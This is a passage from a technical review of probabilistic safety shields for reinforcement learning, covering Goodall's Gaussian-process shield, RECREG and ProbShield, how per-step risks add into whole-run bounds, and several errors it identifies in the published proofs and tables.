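Goodall doubled c repeatedly and tested each new value with 256 simulated runs under the regulator. The first three doublings passed the test and the fourth failed. The ellipsoid's width grows only with the square root of c, so three doublings make the ellipsoid 2.8 times as wide.

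The shield's check needs flat-sided sets, so Goodall then converted the ellipsoid into a polytope, starting from a box inside it. This kind of conversion can lose much of the ellipsoid's volume in high dimensions. A box inside an 11-dimensional ellipsoid fills at most about 0.2% of it.

The resulting set was tiny compared with the range of states that hopping requires. Goodall's main account of the results says that, with a recovery horizon of 100 steps, the shield overrode the learned policy at every step, though an appendix describes nearly all states, rather than all, as unrecoverable. The regulator kept the robot standing for the full 1,000 steps, which earned a return of 1,000 and a safety probability of 100%.

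| Method | Return | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|
| Goodall's shield | 1,000 | 100% |
| Bastani's shield | 1,000 | 100% |
| Dynamic model predictive shielding | 1,000 | 100% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 1,005 | 97.6% |
| PPO with a penalty for violations | 624 | 0% |

The last two methods are forms of constrained reinforcement learning. Goodall's results table marks 1,000 as the best return among the methods with perfect safety, but a robot that never moves earns the same score. The experiment shows that the regulator can keep the robot standing, but not that the shield can switch safely between hopping and standing, because the shield never switched between them.

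Schäfer and colleagues verified sets for systems with 20 variables, so the number of variables alone does not explain the failure. Their method assumes smooth dynamics, but the forces on a hopping robot change abruptly each time its foot leaves or hits the ground. The linear approximation is also accurate near the standing posture, while hopping is a repeating cycle that takes the robot far from it. Goodall suggests that such systems may need richer or learned backup policies that can stabilise a larger region.

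### What 256 successful runs can show

If the regulator fails from a fraction p of the starting states in a candidate set, the chance that 256 independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)²⁵⁶, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 1.2%. Passing the test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1.2%. Goodall's procedure could test up to eight candidates and keep the largest that passed, which makes it more likely that a bad candidate passes. Dividing the 5% among eight tests to account for this raises the bound to about 2%.

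Either bound applies only to runs of the tested length and to starting states drawn the same way as in the test. Invariance has to hold for all time and from every state in the set, including rare states that random sampling would miss. A learned policy may bring the system to those rare states because it does not choose states at random.

Converting the ellipsoid to a polytope adds a smaller problem. A robot that starts in a polytope inside an invariant ellipsoid will stay in the ellipsoid but may leave the polytope. The robot is still safe if the whole ellipsoid is safe. But if it can leave the polytope, the shield is not using an invariant set, as the theorem requires.

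Goodall's theorem assumes invariance and guarantees that a 1,000-step Hopper run stays safe with a probability of at least 90%, because a risk of 0.01% per step adds up to 10% over the run. A failure rate of 1.2% inside the supposedly invariant set would be more than a hundred times that per-step risk. If every approved action could carry this extra risk, the total would pass 100% after about 85 steps, and the proof would no longer guarantee anything.

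The weakness did little harm in the Hopper runs because the regulator was in control throughout. Each run therefore resembled one more test of the regulator, and the extra risk applied once per run rather than a thousand times. The weakness would matter much more with a shield that let the robot hop.

More simulation could tighten the bound. About 30,000 runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.01%. The theorem would then need a term for the remaining failure rate and a stated confidence level.

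*A Scalable Controlled Set Invariance Framework with Practical Safety Guarantees* (2019) relaxes the requirement to prove that the backup set is invariant and states a correspondingly weaker guarantee. With this relaxation, computation grows only with the square of the problem's size, and the method worked in a simulation of a Segway. Goodall makes no similar adjustment to the 90% figure for Hopper.

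## From the risk of one step to a bound on the whole run

When random disturbances act on a system, a check can show that the backup policy is unlikely to fail but can't guarantee that it will succeed, because a gust of wind, for example, may arrive at the wrong moment. Over a run of 1,000 steps, an unlikely failure has 1,000 chances to happen.

Goodall calls a policy ε-safe if, from every permitted starting state, the system stays in the safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε. The randomness comes from disturbances and sensor noise.

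The shield checks one action at a time. At step t, it accepts the learned action if the current state is recoverable with probability at least 1 − ε_t, where ε_t is the per-step risk. RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's method, has no invariant set, so its shield instead requires the probability of ever becoming unsafe under the backup policy to be below ε_t. Both 2026 papers bound the risk of the whole run by the sum of the per-step risks.

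### Why the risks add up

The proof compares the real run with a set of imagined runs, one for each step t. The imagined run for step t is identical to the real one up to that step and meets the same disturbances afterwards. In it, the system takes the learned action at step t and follows the backup policy from then on. Let F_t be the event that the shield accepts the learned action at step t and this imagined run leaves the safe set. The shield's check ensures that F_t has a probability of at most ε_t.

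Now suppose that the real run leaves the safe set, and let t be the step of the last learned action before that. After step t only the backup policy acted, so the real run matches the imagined one up to the failure, and F_t has occurred. If there was no learned action before the failure, the backup policy acted from the start. But then the system cannot have failed, because it began in the invariant set. Every failure therefore involves at least one of the events F_t, and

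P(failure) ≤ P(F₀) + P(F₁) + … ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + …

The first inequality is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The bound holds even when the events are dependent, which matters here because one strong gust can make many of the imagined runs fail at once. Steps at which the shield overrides the agent add nothing to the sum.

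Goodall's printed proof is slightly different. It includes the claim that at every step the backup policy can return the system to the invariant set with probability at least 1 − ε_t, which is false on some paths. A learned action with a risk of 1% may lead, one time in a hundred, to a state from which failure is certain. The bound still holds, because the sum already included that 1% when the shield accepted the action.

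### What the published settings guarantee

A cart-pole run in Goodall's experiments lasts 200 steps. If the risk per step is 10⁻⁴, the risks add up to at most 200 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.02, so the run stays safe with a probability of at least 0.98. The results table gives this bound, but its caption gives the per-step risk as 10⁻⁵, which would make the bound 0.998. The caption is probably wrong, because the table's bound for Hopper is also based on a risk of 10⁻⁴.

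The version of RECREG that uses neural networks tolerates a risk of 0.01 per step. Goodall and Belardinelli tested it on Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated vehicles drive to goals past hazards, with episodes of 1,000 steps. Over one episode the risks sum to 10, so the theorem's lower bound on the probability of staying safe is 1 − 10 = −9, which guarantees nothing. The bound reaches zero after 100 steps. In the Atari game Seaquest, where an episode can last 27,000 steps, the sum is 270.

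Replacing the union bound with an exact calculation would not fix this. If every action independently carried the full 1% risk, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Most accepted actions probably carry much less risk than the shield allows, so the system can be far safer in practice, but the theorem cannot show how much safer. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that choosing ε_t freely gives up the formal guarantee. Guaranteeing a 90% chance of staying safe over 27,000 steps would need a per-step risk of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶.

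Some older shields have the same problem. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, discuss shields that block an action only if it raises the probability of eventual failure by more than a set factor. In their example, with a limit of 0.1, such a shield accepts each of two successive risky actions, but a policy that takes both fails with a probability above 0.1.

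### A run that starts with some risk

In the proof above, the system begins in the invariant set, where the backup policy cannot fail. Goodall and Belardinelli's Theorem 1 requires only that the backup policy's own risk from the starting state be below ε, and that the per-step risks add up to at most ε. These weaker conditions are not enough to guarantee the bound on the whole run.

Suppose ε is 10%, a run lasts 100 steps, and the per-step risk is 0.1%. A car starts on a steep, icy driveway, where even the best possible driving has a 9% chance of a crash. The road beyond the driveway is clear, and the backup policy has no further risk there. The starting risk of 9% is below 10%, so both conditions of the theorem hold.

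At the first step every action carries a risk of at least 9%, so the shield overrides the learned policy and the backup policy drives down. If the car survives, the learned policy proposes 99 actions, each with a risk of 0.09%, and the shield accepts them all. The probability of surviving the whole run is

0.91 × 0.9991⁹⁹ ≈ 0.832,

so the car crashes with a probability of almost 17%, not 10%.

The error is in the step of the proof that bounds the risk before the last learned action. It charges each earlier step i at most ε_i, but backup actions at the start of a run can carry a risk close to ε. To repair the theorem, add one more event to the union bound, namely that the backup policy would fail if it acted from the very beginning. The condition then becomes

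starting risk + ε₀ + ε₁ + … ≤ ε.

In the example, the risk at the driveway uses 9 of the 10 percentage points and leaves 1 for the rest of the run, or about 0.01% per step. Without the repair, the two original conditions still keep the total below 2ε. The flaw is harmless in tasks whose starting states carry almost no risk, and it does not affect Goodall's theorem, which assumes that the run starts in the invariant set.

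### Dividing the budget over time

The total ε is a risk budget, and the designer has to decide how much of it each step may use. The simplest choice is equal shares, ε_t = ε/T for a run of T steps. This does not work for a run without a fixed end, because the shares would shrink to zero. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest for that case

ε_t = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so these shares add up to exactly ε. (In the Gaussian process paper Goodall prints the formula without the 6. That version is also safe, but it uses only a sixth of the budget.)

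For a budget of 10%, the two rules allow these risks:

| Step | Equal shares over 1,000 steps | Series for endless runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.01% | 6.1% |
| 10th | 0.01% | 0.061% |
| 100th | 0.01% | 0.00061% |
| 1,000th | 0.01% | 0.0000061% |

The series allows more risk at each of the first 24 steps, which together receive over 97% of the whole budget, and less at every later step. This suits a task in which the risky part comes first. A delivery robot that has to cross a busy road at step 500 would have almost none of the budget left for the crossing.

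Both rules fix the shares in advance, so if a step does not use all of its share, the rest is lost. Goodall and Belardinelli consider equal shares typically too conservative. They describe a residual budget that starts at ε and shrinks only as the agent takes risks, though it is difficult to decide how much to subtract.

Suppose the budget is 5%, and the only way home leads over a bridge that collapses under the robot with a probability of 4%. Every action before the bridge has an eventual risk of 4%, because the bridge still lies ahead. If the shield subtracted this eventual risk after each action, the budget would drop to 1% after the first step, and the shield would then override every learned action on the way to the bridge. It would be charging for the same bridge again and again. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore subtract only the immediate risk, the probability r that the very next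 state is unsafe, and adjust the rest for the fact that the system has survived. A budget b then becomes

b′ = (b − r) / (1 − r).

The robot now pays for the bridge once, when it crosses.

However, this rule fails when an action causes a failure that happens later. Suppose a car crosses patches of ice, and each patch has a 4% chance of starting a slide that no driver can stop. The car hits the barrier a few steps after the slide begins. With a budget of 5%, the shield accepts the first patch. The immediate risk is zero because any crash would come later, so the shield subtracts nothing from the budget. If the car gets across, the budget is still 5% and the shield accepts the next patch too. Over ten patches, the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%.

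Theorem 1 does not cover this rule, because the ten allowances of 5% add up to 50%. The rule needs to count the risk of the slide when the slide begins, without counting the risk of the bridge more than once.

### A budget for each possible outcome

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves this problem for systems with finitely many states and known transition probabilities. Its method, ProbShield, attaches a safety level q to the current state, which is the highest probability of eventual failure that the agent may still incur. The run starts at q = ε.

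When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a new level for every state that the action could lead to. The choice must satisfy two conditions:

- The average of the new levels, weighted by the probabilities of the states, is at most q.
- No state receives a level below its minimal risk, meaning the failure probability under the safest possible policy.

On the ice, a slide leads to certain failure, so the sliding state must receive a level of 1. With q = 0.05, the level q′ for a successful crossing has to satisfy

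0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × q′ ≤ 0.05,

which gives q′ ≤ 0.0104. The agent may cross one patch but not a second. On the way to the bridge, each step leads to a state whose minimal risk is 4%, and the agent can simply carry its 5% along until it crosses.

The safety proof is short. An unsafe state has a minimal risk of 1, so its level is 1. By the first condition, the expected level never rises above its starting value ε. Since levels are never negative, the expected level is at least the probability of having reached an unsafe state, so that probability is at most ε.

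An agent can also allow different levels of risk for different outcomes. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and taking a risk increases the reward only in the first, an agent with an overall risk limit of 5% can allow 10% in the first state and none in the second, provided that the second has a risk-free policy. This freedom lets the best policy under ProbShield earn almost as much reward as the best safe policy, and the gap closes as the estimates of minimal risk improve.

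These estimates must not be too low, because the agent could then assign a state a level that no policy can achieve. Value iteration, the standard algorithm for such problems, approaches the minimal risk from below, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use variants that also compute an upper bound.

They need exact transition probabilities, which is a strong requirement. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces them with ranges estimated from data, and reports that shields built on single best estimates can violate the safety limit. *ProSh* tracks a similar budget without a known model, but its budget is an expected discounted cost, not a failure probability.

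### Why the agent has to commit itself

ProbShield requires the agent to declare levels for states it may never visit. Heck and colleagues prove that a simpler shield, one that only monitors the run and leaves every safe policy alone, cannot in general guarantee safety.

Their counterexample has a failure limit of 50%. The agent enters one of two rooms at random, with equal probability. Each room has a harmless action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room, whichever room it is, fails half the time and so meets the limit. A shield that never interferes with a policy that meets the limit must therefore allow the fatal action in both rooms. It then also allows a policy that takes the fatal action in both rooms and always fails.

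The shield has information only about the room the agent ended up in, but the probability of failure also depends on what the agent would have done in the other room. A shield can rely on an assumption about the paths not taken. Heck and colleagues describe a pessimistic shield that assumes the worst about all other paths. In their experiments, it permitted the same actions as a classical shield that tolerates no avoidable increase in risk. An optimistic shield, which assumes the best, blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weak.

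Another solution, used by ProbShield, is to make the agent allocate its 50% risk allowance before chance picks the room, so that it can take the fatal action in one room but not in both. Heck and colleagues instead have the shield record which actions it has allowed after which histories, and allow more only if the total risk stays within the limit. The resulting shields are safe and much more permissive than the pessimistic one, but they can need large records.

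### ProbShield against RECREG

Goodall and Belardinelli compared ProbShield with RECREG's exact mode, in which RECREG also knows the transition probabilities. They used four small tasks, including a bridge crossing and a simplified Pac-Man. Each cell gives the return, with the measured safety probability in brackets.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG, exact mode | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 (0.951) | −26.0 (0.990) |
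| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.933 (0.978) |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3 (0.997) | 19.0 (0.985) |
| Mini Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.995 (0.997) | 0.966 (0.993) |

RECREG earned the higher return on all four. Two safety figures are below the requirement, RECREG's for media streaming and ProbShield's for the colour bomb, but both shortfalls are within the reported margin of error.

ProbShield allows policies that are nearly as good as any safe policy, so in theory it should not lose this comparison. Its agent probably failed to find those policies. It has to learn a level for every possible next state as well as an action, and Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the lower returns to this larger set of choices. The bridge crossing supports their explanation, because RECREG earned the full return there with no measured failures. A policy that takes no risk was therefore good enough, and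 ProbShield's agent still did worse. Media streaming is less clear, because RECREG failed in about 5% of runs there and ProbShield in 1%, so some of RECREG's extra return may have come from taking more risk.

### Measuring the risk of one action by simulation

All of these budgets require the shield to determine the risk of a single action. For a small system with known probabilities, a program can calculate this risk exactly. For a robot with continuous states, designers have estimated it by running repeated simulations with disturbances drawn at random from a known distribution.

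*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* does this by fitting boxes around simulated recoveries. The backup controller plans a path to an equilibrium, ignoring the disturbances, then steers back towards that path whenever a disturbance pushes the system off it. The program simulates this recovery many times and, for each time step, fits a box around all the simulated deviations from the planned path. The action passes if every box, placed around its point on the path, lies inside the safe set and the last one also lies inside the invariant set.

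A box that contains every simulated deviation may still miss some real ones. According to the paper's first lemma, the box contains a new deviation with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of simulations K satisfies

K ≥ (n log(2eK/n) + log(4/δ)) / ε²,

where n is the number of state variables and δ is the probability that the simulations were unrepresentative. The factor 1/ε² makes small risks very expensive. For the four variables of a cart-pole, with ε = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 0.01, the formula requires about 10 billion simulations.

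The experiments used 1,500 samples, which by the same formula guarantees only that each box contains about 84% of deviations. The remaining 16% adds up over the time steps, exceeding 100% with seven boxes. The program also computed the boxes once, from a single starting state, and reused them everywhere, which Li and Bastani admit breaks the guarantee.

The measured results were much better than the theory guarantees. The robust shield kept the system safe in all runs of a cart-pole and two simulated vehicles, with 50 scenarios and three random seeds. If that means 150 runs for each system, the failure rate was below about 2% with 95% confidence. The original shield, whose check leaves out disturbances, was only slightly safer than the learned policy alone. These results are good evidence that a shield has to account for noise, but they don't establish that it achieves any particular small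 risk.

Even with enough simulations, the theorem would guarantee only that if the current state is recoverable with high probability, the state one step later very probably is too. Li and Bastani note that they cannot extend this to an endless run, because a large disturbance may come at any step. A risk budget for endless runs, which allows less and less risk per step, has the same limitation. If every step carries some fixed minimum risk that no controller can avoid, the system will eventually fail.

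### How many simulations must succeed

Statistical model predictive shielding, which Bastani, Li and Xu published in 2021, needs far fewer simulations because it does not fit boxes. The program simulates the learned action and the recovery K times and checks only whether each attempt succeeded. The required K comes from the same reasoning as the 256 Hopper runs.

If the true risk of an action is greater than ε, all K simulations succeed with a probability below (1 − ε)ᴷ. The shield should accept such an action with a probability of at most δ, so it needs (1 − ε)ᴷ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives

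K ≥ log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − ε)).

Goodall quotes this formula with an extra 1, which covers rounding up to a whole number. For small ε the denominator is almost equal to ε, so ten times less risk requires ten times as many simulations. With δ = 0.01:

| Per-step risk ε | Simulations per check |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | about 460 |
| 10⁻⁴ | about 46,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | about 460,000 |

Goodall gives 46,000 as the number of simulations per check for 10⁻⁵, but that is the number for 10⁻⁴. The caption of the results table has the same factor-of-ten discrepancy. Goodall considers even 46,000 simulations per check infeasible and calculates the risk from a formula instead of sampling.

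The deep version of RECREG does sample, running 512 simulations per check with a tolerated risk of 0.01. That is more simulations than the 460 in the table, but Goodall and Belardinelli accept an action if at most 1% of its simulations fail, which allows up to five failures. An action whose true risk is somewhat above 1% will therefore often pass.

The value of δ also matters over a whole run. If each of 200 checks has a 1% chance of accepting an action that is too risky, the chances add up to 200%. To keep their sum at 1%, each check needs δ = 0.00005. K grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so for a risk of 10⁻⁴ the number of simulations roughly doubles, to 99,000.

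A designer who wants only a bound on the whole run can manage with far fewer. The union bound does not require every accepted action to be low in risk. It requires only that an action rarely be both accepted and fatal. For an action with true risk p, the probability of this is

p(1 − p)ᴷ,

since all K simulations must succeed and the real recovery must then fail. A very dangerous action almost never passes, and a nearly safe one almost never fails. The worst case lies in between, at p = 1/(K + 1), where the probability is about 1/(2.718 K). With about 3,700 simulations it is at most 10⁻⁴ for any action whatsoever. Over 200 steps this gives the same 98% as in Goodall's table, with no separate δ, although the shield can no longer vouch for any single action as strongly.

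All these counts assume that the simulator draws its disturbances from the true distribution. If it underestimates the wind, running more simulations makes the risk estimate more precise but does not correct the error caused by the wrong distribution.

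## Checking recovery with a learned model of the dynamics

Goodall's shield learns the dynamics from the steps the system has already taken, then calculates the range of likely recoveries with formulas.

### Predicting one step

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Here the unknown function maps the current state and action to the resulting change in a state variable, Δ. Many functions are possible before any data arrive, and each observation makes those that pass far from it less likely. The functions' predictions at a new input follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean and a standard deviation.

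The designer expresses how smooth the function should be through a kernel, which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs z and z′. Goodall uses the squared exponential kernel:

k(z, z′) = α² exp(−½ Σᵢ (zᵢ − z′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²)

The number α is the typical size of the changes. The length-scale ℓᵢ is the distance over which input variable i has to move before the function's values become largely unrelated. Given past inputs and the changes y that followed them, the prediction at z has

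mean m(z) = k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and variance s²(z) = k(z, z) − k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k\*,

where k\* lists the kernel values between z and each past input, K holds the kernel values among the past inputs, and σ² is the variance of the noise. (The variance formula in Goodall lacks the inverse, which is a misprint.)

A simple example has one input variable, with α = 1, ℓ = 1 and σ² = 0.01, and a single observation in which the state changed by 0.5.

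| Distance from the observed input | Predicted change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Far from the data, the prediction returns to "no change" with the full standard deviation α. This suits a shield because the range of predictions widens in unfamiliar states, so the shield overrides the agent more often.

The width depends heavily on the length-scale, though. With ℓ = 5, the standard deviation at distance 1 is 0.22 instead of 0.80. The variance formula uses the past inputs but not the past outcomes y, so a surprising outcome widens the predictions only when the program refits α, ℓ and σ by searching for the values that make the observed data most probable.

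Goodall trains a separate Gaussian process for each state variable, by default on 1,000 past steps. The approach comes from PILCO, a reinforcement learning algorithm without safety constraints that Deisenroth and Rasmussen published in 2011.

### Carrying the uncertainty forward

A recovery takes many steps, and after the first one the program has only a distribution over possible states. Each of these states leads to a different distribution at the next step, so the exact overall distribution is an integral over all of them. It has no closed form and is generally not Gaussian.

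Moment matching replaces the exact result with the normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. The mean and covariance have exact formulas when the kernel is squared exponential and the input is normally distributed. The program uses this normal distribution as the input to the next step and discards everything else about the exact result. The earlier paper *Safe Policy Search with Gaussian Process Models* (2017) used the same approximation.

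From step to step, the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ change as follows:

μ(t) = μ(t − 1) + μ_Δ(t)

Σ(t) = Σ(t − 1) + Σ_Δ(t) + cov[Δ(t), x(t − 1)] + cov[x(t − 1), Δ(t)]

The covariances at the end describe how the controller's correction depends on the state. In the one-variable example from the section on backup controllers, the backup rule halves the deviation at each step, so Δ = −0.5x. If x has variance 1, then Δ has variance 0.25 and the two covariances are −0.5 each. The new variance is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.25. Without the covariances it would be 1.25, and the predicted uncertainty would grow even though the controller is shrinking the deviation. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, warn that leaving out such covariances can make a prediction too cautious or too confident, depending on their sign.

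The calculation works because the backup policy is linear, which keeps the state and the control jointly normal. The learned policy can still be any neural network, because the program evaluates it only once, at the observed state, and then treats its action as a fixed number. A neural backup policy would be harder to handle because the program would have to pass a distribution of states through it, which Goodall notes would require sampling.

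A normal distribution with the correct mean and variance can still have the wrong tails. Suppose x has a standard normal distribution and the next state is x², which has mean 1 and variance 2. The matching normal distribution gives a probability below 0.01% of landing more than 3.82 standard deviations above the mean, but the true probability is 1.1%. Most dynamics are much closer to linear within the range of likely states, but a shield depends on estimating the probability of such rare outcomes correctly. *Safety Guarantees for Planning Based on Iterative Gaussian Processes*, a 2019 paper on formal bounds for such predictions, states that Gaussian approximations tend to underestimate uncertainty and miss cases in which the outcomes split into separate groups.

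The printed formulas in Goodall also have no term for disturbances, although Goodall describes the result as covering them. The variance s² measures only the uncertainty about the function, which shrinks as data accumulate. Each step also brings a new disturbance, which more data cannot remove, and Hewing and colleagues add its variance at every step. If the software does not do the same, a well-trained model will understate the uncertainty in its predicted recoveries.

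### Testing the ellipsoids

At each step t of the predicted recovery, the program forms an ellipsoid around the mean:

(x − μ(t))ᵀ Σ(t)⁻¹ (x − μ(t)) ≤ z²

The number z sets its size in standard deviations. Goodall requires Φ(z) ≥ 1 − ε_t, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z and ε_t is the per-step risk. The experiments used z = 3.82 for a risk of 10⁻⁴. A risk of 10⁻⁵ would require z to be at least 4.26. This is further evidence that the 10⁻⁵ in the caption of the results table is a mistake.

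With these ellipsoids, the shield's check has four steps:

1. Start from the observed state, with the variance of the sensor noise.
2. Predict the result of the learned policy's action.
3. Predict the remaining steps up to N under the backup policy.
4. Test that every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and that the last one lies in the invariant set.

The printed algorithm omits the second step and includes only the backup controller, but Goodall's definition of a recoverable state includes the learned action.

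If the safe set is a box, with limits aᵢ and bᵢ for each variable, the ellipsoid lies inside when

aᵢ ≤ μᵢ − z√Σᵢᵢ and μᵢ + z√Σᵢᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i.

In Goodall's cart-pole task, the pole must stay within 0.2095 radians of upright. Suppose the predicted angle at one step is 0.15 radians. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the ellipsoid reaches 0.188 and the check succeeds, but if it is 0.02, the ellipsoid reaches 0.226 and the check fails, even though the predicted angle is within the limit.

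A polytope is a region with flat faces, described by inequalities aⱼᵀx ≤ bⱼ. The ellipsoid lies inside when

aⱼᵀμ + z√(aⱼᵀΣaⱼ) ≤ bⱼ for every face j.

The square root is the standard deviation of the state in the direction of that face, so this is the box test applied in a slanted direction. Goodall finds the farthest point of the ellipsoid with a numerical optimiser, but the formula gives the same answer directly. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) uses the formula in this form.

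For an obstacle, the ellipsoid has to stay outside. If the obstacle is a polytope, it is enough that the whole ellipsoid lies beyond one of its faces:

aⱼᵀμ − z√(aⱼᵀΣaⱼ) > bⱼ for at least one j.

Near a corner, an ellipsoid can miss the obstacle and still fail this test, so the shield may override without need.

Goodall's shield checks only states, whereas Koller and colleagues also check that every control the backup policy might output is within the motors' limits. This matters because a motor at its limit no longer follows the linear rule that the predictions depend on.

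### What Theorem 4.1 promises

Goodall's central theorem connects these checks to the probability of recovery. It makes three assumptions:

- **Smooth dynamics.** The dynamics and the backup policy are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change.
- **A calibrated model.** With probability at least 1 − δ, there is a number β > 0 such that ‖f(x(t), u(t), w(t)) − μ(t)‖₁ ≤ β tr(Σ(t)) at every step of the recovery and for every possible disturbance w. The left side is the total prediction error over all state variables, and tr(Σ) is the sum of their variances.
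- **Near-Gaussian predictions.** The skewness, kurtosis and higher-order features of the true distribution are small enough to ignore.

If every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and at least one lies in the invariant set, the state is recoverable with probability at least 1 − ε_t. This conclusion holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The union bound from the previous section extends the guarantee to a whole run.

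The algorithm is slightly stricter than the theorem because it requires the last ellipsoid to be inside the invariant set. A recovery whose ellipsoid fits inside the set at step 12 but has grown too large by step 20, the last step, would satisfy the theorem but fail the algorithm's check.

The theorem includes a risk ε_t from the disturbance at each step and a risk δ that the model's error bounds fail. The risks ε_t add up over the run because a new disturbance arrives at every step. The model's errors come from one fixed function, so δ counts only once if the error bounds hold for all states and actions simultaneously. If the ε_t sum to ε = 2% and δ = 1%, the run stays safe with a probability of at least 97%. Goodall's results table gives 98% for the cart-pole, without subtracting δ.

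### Smooth dynamics

The cart-pole, the cars and the moving points in Goodall's smaller tasks satisfy the first assumption within their normal range. It is doubtful whether the hopping robot does, because its contact forces change abruptly.

Using the squared exponential kernel means assuming more smoothness than the theorem requires. Functions drawn from a Gaussian process with this kernel have no kinks, so a model trained on data from both sides of an impact will tend to smooth the impact out. Its predictions near the contact can then be wrong while its estimated uncertainty is low, even if the true dynamics are Lipschitz continuous.

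### A calibration constant that the check leaves out

The calibration assumption follows *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017), which assumes that the prediction error is at most β times the sum of the standard deviations. The algorithm checks an interval whose width is proportional to β, so allowing errors ten times as large makes the interval ten times as wide.

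In Goodall's shield, β appears in the theorem but not in the ellipsoid, whose size depends only on z. The theorem requires only that some β exist, and a large enough one always exists if the errors are finite and the variances are not zero. The assumption as printed therefore rules out almost nothing. With β = 10, the true next state could lie ten standard deviations from the prediction, outside an ellipsoid with a radius of 3.82.

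The units do not match either, because Goodall uses variances where Berkenkamp and colleagues use standard deviations. If each of four variables has a standard deviation of 0.001, the standard deviations add up to 0.004 and the variances to 0.000004, so β would have to be a thousand times larger to give the same bound.

The literature does offer a formula for β. Both Goodall and Koller and colleagues quote a result of the form

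β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where λ describes the noise and γ measures how much information the observations could carry about the function. B is an upper limit on the function's complexity, as measured by the kernel. Engineers have to assume a value for B, because a finite set of observations cannot rule out a more complicated function that happens to pass through the same points.

Koller and colleagues build β into their ellipsoids from the start. At each step they multiply the model's standard deviation by β, then add a margin for the curvature of the dynamics and the spread of possible states. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the real trajectory stays inside all the ellipsoids of a recovery. This guarantee does not weaken as the run gets longer.

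This is partly because they solve an easier problem. Their system is deterministic, with noise only in the measurements, so no new disturbance can occur during a recovery. They chose this setting because it is hard to design a backup controller with a guaranteed safe region for a system with random disturbances. Goodall allows random disturbances, but with a less rigorous argument.

The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) describes this division in the wider field. Probabilistic methods such as moment matching follow the model's distribution through time, while robust methods carry forward confidence bounds on a fixed unknown function. It presents robust methods as a response to safety-critical systems, which must always satisfy their constraints.

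### Testing for a Gaussian shape

Goodall tested the third assumption by drawing 5,000 simulated trajectories from a trained model and measuring the skewness and kurtosis of the states at each step. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of it lies far from the centre. For a normal distribution with n variables, Mardia's skewness should be close to 0 and Mardia's kurtosis close to n(n + 2). A step failed if either measure differed from its expected value at the 5% significance level.

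| Task | Steps reported | Steps that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 22 | 3 |
| Mountain car | 22 | 2 |
| Obstacle | 21 | 13 |
| Obstacle 2, 3 and 4 (one shared test) | 20 | 13 |
| Road | 6 | 1 |
| Road in two dimensions | 6 | 1 |

With two tests at the 5% level, about 10% of steps should fail even if the distribution is normal. The cart-pole, mountain car and road results are compatible with that, but the obstacle results are not. In the obstacle tasks, a point moves across a plane towards a goal and has to avoid forbidden rectangles. In the first of these tasks, the skewness grew from 0.022 at the start to 0.118 at step 20. In the shared test for the other three, every step from 11 to 20 failed.

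Goodall concludes that the predictions are broadly Gaussian in most tasks and that some failures are marginal. But the failures late in the obstacle recoveries are more than marginal, and four of the ten tasks in the main results are obstacle tasks.

With so many samples, the test can also detect differences too small to matter. Chance alone would produce a skewness of about 0.024 here. If all the excess at step 20 came from a single direction, the skewness in that direction would be about 0.3. This asymmetry is mild near the centre, but it could make the tail beyond 3.82 standard deviations several times heavier on one side.

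The obstacle tasks also have linear dynamics, a linear backup policy and symmetric disturbances, so real recoveries in them should have no skewness. The asymmetry must come from the learned model or from the approximate method that Goodall used to draw samples from it. The paper names the sampling method as a possible cause. The failures are therefore evidence of a flaw in the calculation inside the model.

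Passing the test is weaker evidence than it seems. The samples came from the learned model, so the test cannot check whether the model matches the real system. The two measures also rescale the samples by their own covariance, so an ellipsoid half the correct size would pass as easily as a correct one. And at a risk of 10⁻⁴, an average of only 0.5 out of 5,000 samples should fall in the tail that the shield is supposed to control.

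The type of noise matters too. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise* (2025) found in experiments with three simulated systems that Gaussian bounds often failed to hold with their stated confidence when the noise was not Gaussian. Goodall's disturbances are uniform between fixed limits, and the largest possible one is only 1.7 standard deviations from zero. This is a favourable case. A machine occasionally hit by violent gusts would be a harder test.

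### Errors that repeat

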